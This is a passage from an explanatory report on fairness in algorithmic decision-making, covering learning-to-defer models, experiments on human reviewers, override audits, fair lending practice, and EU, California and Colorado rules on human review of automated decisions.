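Organisations should therefore measure referral rates by group. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) does this for models that predict pupils' answers to mathematics questions. With a target referral rate of 20%, the models referred 19–22% of cases in each gender category. The rate rose with age, from 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in years 9 to 11, probably because older pupils had harder questions. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) gives a method for setting each group's referral rate in advance, based on how many experts are available, while enforcing a fairness constraint.

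### Learning when to defer

A model's uncertainty is a good reason to pass on a case only if the reviewer is likely to do better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, therefore train the model on the reviewer's past decisions as well as the correct answers. Their method, learning to defer, minimises

Σ [(1 − sᵢ) × ℓ(yᵢ, mᵢ) + sᵢ × (ℓ(yᵢ, rᵢ) + γ)]

Here sᵢ is 1 if the model sends case i to the reviewer and 0 if it decides the case itself. The label is yᵢ, the model's answer is mᵢ and the reviewer's answer is rᵢ. The loss ℓ measures how bad a mistake is, and γ is the penalty for each review. The model learns to predict from the inputs where the reviewer tends to go wrong, and it sends a case to the reviewer when its own expected loss exceeds the reviewer's expected loss plus γ. If the reviewer were equally reliable on every case, this would be the same as ordinary selective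 prediction.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. With invented error rates and a review cost of 0.05, where a mistake costs 1, the two rules make opposite choices:

| | Model's error rate | Doctor's error rate | Confidence rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pigment | 30% | 40% | Doctor decides | Model decides |
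| With pigment | 15% | 5% | Model decides | Doctor decides |

With 100 cases of each kind, both rules send the doctor 100 cases. The confidence rule leads to 55 mistakes, while learning to defer leads to 35.

To make the system fairer, the researchers add a penalty for differences between groups' error rates in the final decisions, whether the model or the reviewer made them. The model can then decide more cases itself for a group that the reviewer treats badly.

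They tested the method on COMPAS and health insurance records with three kinds of simulated reviewer. It balanced accuracy and fairness better than a confidence rule when the reviewer was accurate but ignored fairness, and when the reviewer was highly biased. The third reviewer was unreliable for one subgroup and less accurate overall than the model. The model learned to pass fewer cases from that subgroup to this reviewer, and the best combinations of model and reviewer were more accurate than either alone.

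Real reviewers would probably help less than simulated ones. The simulated reviewer of COMPAS cases knew whether each defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which revealed the correct prediction for everyone who had. Real reviewers also change their habits, so a routing rule trained on last year's decisions may misroute this year's cases.

*A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) explains that checking the model and the reviewer separately is not enough. Suppose groups A and B each have 50 applicants with routine files and 50 with unusual ones. The table shows how many the model and the reviewer would each approve.

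| | Model, routine | Model, unusual | Reviewer, routine | Reviewer, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Group B | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |

Either the model or the reviewer, deciding alone, would approve 50 people in each group. But if the model decides the routine files and the reviewer the unusual ones, the lender approves 60 people in group A and 40 in group B.

Charusaie and Samadi choose the model's decisions and the routing rule together, subject to limits on the gap between groups or on the share of cases that people review. On census data, their method kept the difference in error rates within the chosen limits for new cases. The reviewer was again simulated, and was 85% accurate for white people and 60% accurate for others.

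A model can also pass cases to a human reviewer when its prediction looks unfair. The method in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) first looks for suspicious group patterns, such as predicting a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but only 40% of other people with one. For each person who fits such a pattern, it then compares the outcomes of similar people in a favoured group, such as white men, with those of similar people outside it. If 8 of the 10 most similar white men had a high income but only 3 of the 10 most similar other people did, the prediction would be suspect.

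The method sends confident but suspect predictions to a reviewer, together with the pattern and the comparison, which give the reviewer some of the information that a single file lacks. It reduced differences between groups among the cases the model kept, but this does not show whether reviewers decide the cases sent to them well. When a prediction is both suspect and uncertain, the method reverses it automatically. Many organisations would want a person to look at those cases too.

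### What should the reviewer see?

Explanations of a model's output can make reviewers more willing to accept its bias. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked participants to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers had trained the models to be biased against women or against graduates of women's colleges. Some participants saw a chart showing how much each input contributed to the prediction.

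The chart helped participants notice bias when gender was an input, but not when the college acted as a proxy for it. In both cases, participants who saw the chart agreed more with the model's biased predictions, and their decisions became less fair.

The researchers then told participants that the model favoured men, and told some of them how strongly each college was associated with gender. When told both facts, people who had worked with the proxy model recognised the bias more often and predicted repayment for more of the disadvantaged applicants. This is a good reason to give reviewers the list of flagged proxies as well as keeping it in the model's documentation.

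The kind of explanation also affects which problems people notice, as Dodge, Liao and colleagues found in an experiment with more than 160 online workers (*Explaining Models*, 2019). According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, comparisons with similar cases helped people notice inconsistent treatment, while descriptions of how each input affected the decision made people more confident that they understood the model and more likely to think it fair. An organisation that judges explanations by how much reviewers like them could therefore choose the less useful kind.

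A more direct approach is to show reviewers how biased the model is. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 Americans, half Black and half white, who had no expertise in parole decisions. Participants decided whether to grant parole based on profiles that the researchers had adapted from the COMPAS data so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending.

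Each participant worked without AI, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's racial bias. The order varied. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the bias readings. They set the recommendations to be right half the time and generated the readings from random numbers.

For each participant, the researchers calculated how much their accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, ignoring the direction of the difference. The last row of the table adds the average difference expected from an unbiased participant who is right 60% of the time.

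| | No AI | AI recommendation | Recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Racial gap in accuracy | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap expected by chance | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made decisions fairer, but their experiment is weak evidence that such charts work. Racial gaps in parole refusals and false positives also fell significantly compared with when participants worked alone. However, a participant who makes only eight decisions judges four candidates of each race, so one mistake changes accuracy for that race by 25 points. Chance differences shrink with more decisions. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions, but chance alone would produce gaps at least as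 large as those they observed. The gap in accuracy by sex also fell, from 24 points to 11, although the chart described only racial bias. A better test would use the same number of decisions in each condition and a model with real biases.

Participants rated usability lower with the chart (65 out of 100) than without AI (76). When asked about the chart, they correctly identified the amount of bias only 65% of the time and its direction only 60% of the time.

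### Does it help to decide before seeing the score?

An organisation can ask reviewers to record their own judgement before it shows them the model's output. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites two studies in which people followed a recommendation more closely when they saw it before making a provisional judgement than after. Following a recommendation too closely is a problem when it is wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on judging defendants in which incorrect advice from a supposed AI system affected people's judgements.

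Reviewers who decide before seeing the model's output can still be influenced by it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts made an estimate, saw the AI's estimate and then gave a final one. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI, so an expert who began at 40% and saw an AI estimate of 60% would typically finish near 50%. The AI influenced them whether its advice improved their estimate or made it worse.

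*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyzes one earlier experiment and reaches a similar conclusion. Deciding first can bring people's overall reliance on AI closer to the right level, but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

Recording a reviewer's independent judgement is still useful because it shows how they would have decided without the model. The organisation can then find out whether the model or the reviewer introduced a disparity. The records also provide the data on reviewers needed for learning to defer. Recording judgements takes time, so an organisation might do this for a random sample of cases.

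### Time, authority and a record of overrides

Reviewers need enough time to look beyond the score, access to facts that the model lacks, and authority to act on them. Approval rules can discourage overrides. In Allegheny County, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to depart from a mandatory label but not to follow it. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes a wrong label harder to correct. One remedy is to require a short written reason in a random sample of cases, whether the worker follows the label or departs from it.

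Supervisors should compare override rates between groups, counting overrides that help the person separately from those that hurt. They should also compare these rates among people with similar scores, because judges in Kentucky overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

Small differences take many cases to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' override rates and d is the difference between them, the number of reviewed cases needed in each group is roughly

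n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For override rates of 10% and 15%, n is about 680 per group, or nearly 1,400 cases in total. For rates of 20% and 25%, n is about 1,090 per group. If only one case in ten comes from the smaller group, detecting the difference between 10% and 15% takes about 3,300 to 4,300 cases in total, depending on which group has the higher rate.

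A reviewer who handles 20 cases a day would need more than three months to reach 1,400. A large lender can therefore check its whole team fairly often, but it will have trouble checking each reviewer, or each range of scores, separately. A small employer may never have enough cases, but it could instead give reviewers matched test files that differ only in signs of group membership.

Reviewers may override the model equally often in two groups but be right more often in one of them, so equal override rates do not prove that review is fair. To check this, an organisation could have a second person decide a random sample of the same files without seeing the first decision.

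### Who should have to prove that review works?

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most evidence contradicts the policies' assumption that people can reliably correct a model. Such policies can also make a flawed system look safe and shift blame to the person using it. After a facial recognition error led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigative work.

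Green proposes requiring an agency to show that oversight works before relying on it. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and some uses would be banned however accurate the algorithm was. It would then test how people work with the algorithm, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it. It would publish the results and seek approval from the public or an elected body. After launch, it would keep monitoring, including checking overrides for racial disparities.

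Review has purposes other than accuracy. Even if reviewers do not improve the average decision, an appeal can let an applicant present a relevant fact that no database contains, get an explanation, and have a person answer for the decision. This is a good reason to offer appeals, but not to rely on them as protection against group disparities, since the people most affected may not appeal. Accountability also requires that the managers who chose the model answer for its faults, as well as the staff who use it.

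Green's proposed burden of proof is heavy for a small agency, and laboratory results may not carry over to daily work. But the randomised child protection trial in Colorado showed that field tests are possible.

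## What do the law and regulated lenders require at a minimum?

US law has forbidden discrimination in lending for about half a century, and for most of that time lenders have used statistical models to decide who gets credit. Their experience is probably the longest record of what organisations do when a regulator expects their models to be fair. *The Fair Lending Model* describes that experience using interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, consultants and regulators. The researchers interviewed no one from smaller lenders or state regulators, and they collected their data before the main federal changes to the rules, so lenders' practices may be weaker today.

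### How lenders test their models

Every lender in the study had a fair lending team. The team first rates each model's risk, giving higher ratings to models that affect customers more directly. It then checks the inputs for protected attributes, obvious proxies and anything with no intuitive connection to creditworthiness. Some teams also check whether any input correlates strongly with a protected attribute. Lenders often sort inputs into three lists: red for banned inputs, yellow for those that need more analysis, and green for those with a clear and defensible connection to credit.

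Lenders also run a disparate impact test on models that approve or price loans. Common measures are the adverse impact ratio and the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If group A averages 640, group B averages 680 and the standard deviation is 80, the standardised mean difference is 0.5. It can show a gap before the lender has chosen a cut-off.

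One institution used a much weaker test. It compared each group's predicted default rate with its historic rate, and rated the model low risk if the predictions did not increase the difference. The model in the original lending example would pass despite its unequal false positive rates, because it flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B, the same shares that default.

When lenders find a disparity, most of them look for a less discriminatory alternative by "drop-one" analysis. They remove one input, retrain the model, measure its performance and the disparity, put the input back and repeat the process with the next one. The figures in this example are invented:

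| Inputs used | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.800 | 0.70 |
| All except income | 0.760 | 0.74 |
| All except age of oldest account | 0.799 | 0.70 |
| All except average age of accounts | 0.799 | 0.71 |
| All except both account ages | 0.792 | 0.82 |

The two account ages contain nearly the same information, so removing either alone has almost no effect. Removing both would lift the ratio above four fifths and lower the AUC by only 1%, but drop-one analysis doesn't test that model because it removes one variable at a time. Several interviewees said the method no longer works for complex models. A few lenders instead run the larger searches described earlier, which compare thousands of models and allow a 1% or 2% loss in performance. One engineer had used a form of adversarial training and found it far more effective than drop-one analysis.

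### Who can refuse a fairer model?

The fair lending team only gives advice. An executive can decide that a fairer model costs too much, keep the original and accept the legal risk. Managers also decide how much performance an alternative may lose, usually case by case, and some companies accept no loss.

One interviewee described modellers who measured performance by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap, at any cut-off, between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers who score below it. Their model scored 0.50, and they rejected alternatives that scored 0.48 and 0.49. Yet lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as conditions change before they retrain it. The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is only 2%, so a lender with both policies would accept a larger loss of performance from delaying retraining than from reducing a disparity.

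A lender that keeps a model with a disparity usually writes a memo for its regulator listing the inputs, the test results, and any fairer models it found, with its reasons for rejecting them. Some institutions justify a disparity by projected losses or common industry practice without looking for another model. One lawyer's firm often skipped the statistical test if a model used only ordinary credit data.

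Interviewees said that lenders test for discrimination mainly because they fear a bad examination, and that lawsuits worry them less. Financial regulators inspect lenders routinely, while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, relies almost entirely on complaints. One engineer said that lenders tested mostly for race and sex, although the law protects other attributes too, because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

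### The wall between modellers and group data

Many lenders keep data on applicants' race and sex away from the people who build their models. A second team holds the data, in which race is usually imputed, and runs the fairness tests. At some companies the modellers may not see the results. One engineer described colleagues who were told only to change a model and had to guess which change would help.

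Some lenders have loosened this arrangement. At one institution, modellers can use an automatic tool that estimates a model's bias without showing them anyone's race. The institution limits how often they may run it, because a modeller with 150 runs could try many small changes and keep those that improved the estimate, slowly training the model on group data.

Lenders keep data on race out of model training because they fear that using race to reduce a disparity is disparate treatment. As a result, many avoid fairness constraints and most other training methods researchers have developed to reduce disparities.

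The law is clearest on separate cut-offs. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, has barred employers from adjusting employment test results or using different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that applied Hardt's method to a hiring test would find that very hard to defend.

A fairness constraint in training is harder to classify, because the finished model need not use anyone's race. Both sides can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that employers may consider,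 before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity.

Defenders of constrained training compare it to designing the exam, because the lender chooses one formula for everybody before any applicant has a result to lose. Opponents reply that the lender has still changed the formula because of race. They can also point out that such a model uses proxies to decide who gets a more lenient cut-off. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* and warned that universities could not reach the same result indirectly. Neither case concerned a predictive model, and admissions officers who consider an applicant's race are doing something different from a lender choosing a general rule.

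As a compromise, some legal teams let engineers train many models without group data and use the data only to choose among them. This is easier to defend than constrained training, because the lender could have adopted any of the candidates without considering race. However, the difference between the two methods is partly one of efficiency. An engineer who picks the fairest of 10,000 accurate models has the same goal as one who trains a single model to minimise error and disparity together, and may end up with much the same model. If the lender's purpose makes constrained training unlawful, it is hard to see why choosing the fairest model is lawful.

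*The Fair Lending Model* rejects the view that the law bars all use of group data in model development. Even if the paper is right, a cautious lender has little reason to be the first to test its position in court.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Disparate impact liability is lenders' main legal reason to measure unintended gaps. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than white workers, and the company had not shown that they were related to the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

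Federal agencies have since moved away from disparate impact. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises large lenders, said in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias cases based solely on statistical evidence. An executive order that April then called for much less enforcement of disparate impact across the government and suggested that such liability is unconstitutional. The CFPB later removed disparate impact from Regulation B, its rule implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

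The change to Regulation B affects what the Bureau enforces but does not settle what the act prohibits. Courts have consistently found that the act covers disparate impact, and since 2024 federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. States can also enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest.

The case for liability is especially strong for predictive models. A model has no intentions, and its designers may not know that it relies on a proxy, so a law against only deliberate discrimination would miss much of the discrimination that can result. The doctrine also allows justified differences, because a lender may keep a practice that meets a legitimate business need if no fairer alternative would meet it as well. Liability also gives companies a reason to check their models. One lawyer in the lending study said that without the legal risk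 "we wouldn't even do this review".

Opponents argue that liability for statistical gaps pushes companies towards quotas, because the safest way to avoid a lawsuit is to equalize outcomes across groups. They say the doctrine thus encourages the racial decision-making that the Constitution and civil rights laws forbid. Groups can also differ for reasons the lender did not cause, and the lender may not know in advance how large a gap is lawful. Some critics add that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, contains no language about effects.

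The interviews support the complaint about uncertainty. Lenders used different measures and tolerances, and several people wanted the regulator to specify a number. But they offer little evidence of quotas. Many lenders kept models with substantial disparities and wrote memos to justify them, which suggests that the doctrine pushed lenders to explain disparities more than to remove them. The researchers did not measure lending outcomes, so the study cannot show how far the doctrine reduced discrimination.

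### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most models that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or determine eligibility for public benefits. Article 10 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. The article sets no maximum gap between groups and does not specify whether to use demographic parity, equalized odds or calibration.

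Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires evidence that the overseers' decisions are fairer than the model's.

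These duties do not yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that in July 2026 the EU delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring. For AI in regulated products, they will begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. A system already on the market will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it after the duties begin, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore avoid the new requirements by installing a credit model in November 2027 and never substantially changing it.

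The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also made it easier to test for bias. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion and health. The original AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, so a bank that buys a credit model may be able to test it for ethnic bias. Organisations did not need this exception to test for bias by sex or age, which are not special categories.

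An organisation may use special-category data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It must record why it needed the data, limit reuse, control access, and protect the data with measures such as replacing names with codes. It must not give other parties access, a restriction that could complicate an independent audit. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An organisation that wants to repeat the test a few years later, as the Amsterdam case suggests it should, may therefore have to collect the data again.

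Article 4a permits deployers and the newly covered providers to test for bias but does not require them to. Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to test for it.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

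In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. This limits an organisation's ability to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever a score recommends.

### California's rules on proxies and human involvement

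California regulates hiring models through its civil rights law. Rules that took effect in October 2025 forbid employers to use an automated system or a selection criterion, including a proxy, that discriminates on a protected basis, subject to the usual legal defences. The rules define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected attribute, but don't specify how close the correlation must be. This definition is close to the loosest one that Tschantz discusses. Using a proxy violates the rules only if the proxy also discriminates.

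The rules do not require employers to test for bias, but in a discrimination case a court can consider whether the employer tested its system, how recent and thorough the tests were, what the results were and how the employer responded. Ignoring a disparity found in testing may therefore weaken the employer's defense. Employers must keep records of their automated systems' data for four years.

Many employers buy these systems, and the vendors may be liable too. US fair lending law covers companies that lend to consumers but not those that sell credit scores. In employment, vendor liability is at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, a pending federal case in California. Derek Mobley alleges that screening tools from Workday, a maker of personnel software, rejected him from more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. In 2024 the judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday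 acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. She did not find in either ruling that the tools discriminated.

California's privacy regulator has separate rules on automated decisions, which apply from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's new law, which takes effect the same day. The California rules cover larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data. They apply only when a system makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

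In California, a business can avoid the rules on automated decisions altogether by having a qualified person review every decision. Colorado's rules may still cover a model that only assists a person, and an applicant there can request human review after a bad outcome.

| Rule | When a person must be involved | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | After certain fully automated decisions, on request | Intervene and consider the applicant's views |
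| AI Act, Article 14 | While a high-risk system is in use | Understand, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system |
| California | Before the decision, if the business wants to avoid the rules | Interpret the output, analyse other relevant information and change the decision |
| Colorado | After an adverse outcome, on request, if commercially reasonable | Consider primary evidence and override the decision |

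A California business covered by the rules must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. Some hiring and admissions tools that assess only a candidate's ability to perform qualify for an exception, but they must work for their purpose and not unlawfully discriminate. This gives businesses a practical reason to test for bias.

### Colorado's right to a human review

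Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new act, SB 26-189, covers decisions about lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, healthcare and government services. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new act leaves out the earlier law's risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. xAI, an AI company, had challenged the 2024 law in court, and a judge paused enforcement in April 2026. According to the National Law Review, the new act made many of xAI's claims moot by removing the obligations on algorithmic discrimination at the centre of the lawsuit.

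The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), describes the remaining requirements. Organisations must tell people when they use a covered system and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, explain the system's role. People can correct factual errors in their data and ask for meaningful human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the act itself, and until 2030 organisations must first be given 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. Existing discrimination law still applies, and the act sets out how courts should divide fault between a system's developer and its user.

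Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The state published a draft in August 2026 and a revised draft on 6 October, and was still hearing objections on 26 October. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked for stronger protections, while business groups wanted more time.

One dispute is over when a model influences a decision enough to be covered. Under the October draft, the state would presume enough influence if the decision-maker looked at the model's output and the final decision matched it. The organisation could rebut this by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that a careful reviewer may agree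 with a model because both are right. That is a fair point about any single case, but the organisation usually has the best evidence of how its staff reached a decision, so asking it to produce that evidence seems reasonable.

Crenshaw also says that the act requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. But Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, says the reviewer must also consider primary evidence, not default to the system's output, and have access to information about the system's inputs, limitations and main factors. These conditions address some of the problems that research has found with human review, especially reviewers who have no information that the model lacks.

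The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) went further. Where feasible, the reviewer would be someone who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. Managers could not steer the result or retaliate, and the reviewer could not use an automated system to help. The state has since revised the draft, so the final requirements may differ.

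Organisations have to offer review only when it is commercially reasonable. Under the August draft, this would depend on the harm to the person, whether it can be reversed, the value of looking at more evidence, the cost, and the organisation's size and access to qualified reviewers. The organisation would have to prove that review was unreasonable. If a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need such as housing, the state would presume that review was reasonable.

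The draft gives the example of a property company that decides not to renew a tenant's lease. The company's model counted past rental violations but had no record that an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. Individual review is well suited to correcting this kind of mistake, but the reviewer would have to consider the tenant's evidence, because running the model again would not help.

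In another example, a shop uses a model to refuse a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the model worked as intended, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal. This review would be enough under the draft, which would not require the reviewer to ask whether the threshold wrongly refuses more good borrowers in one group than in another.
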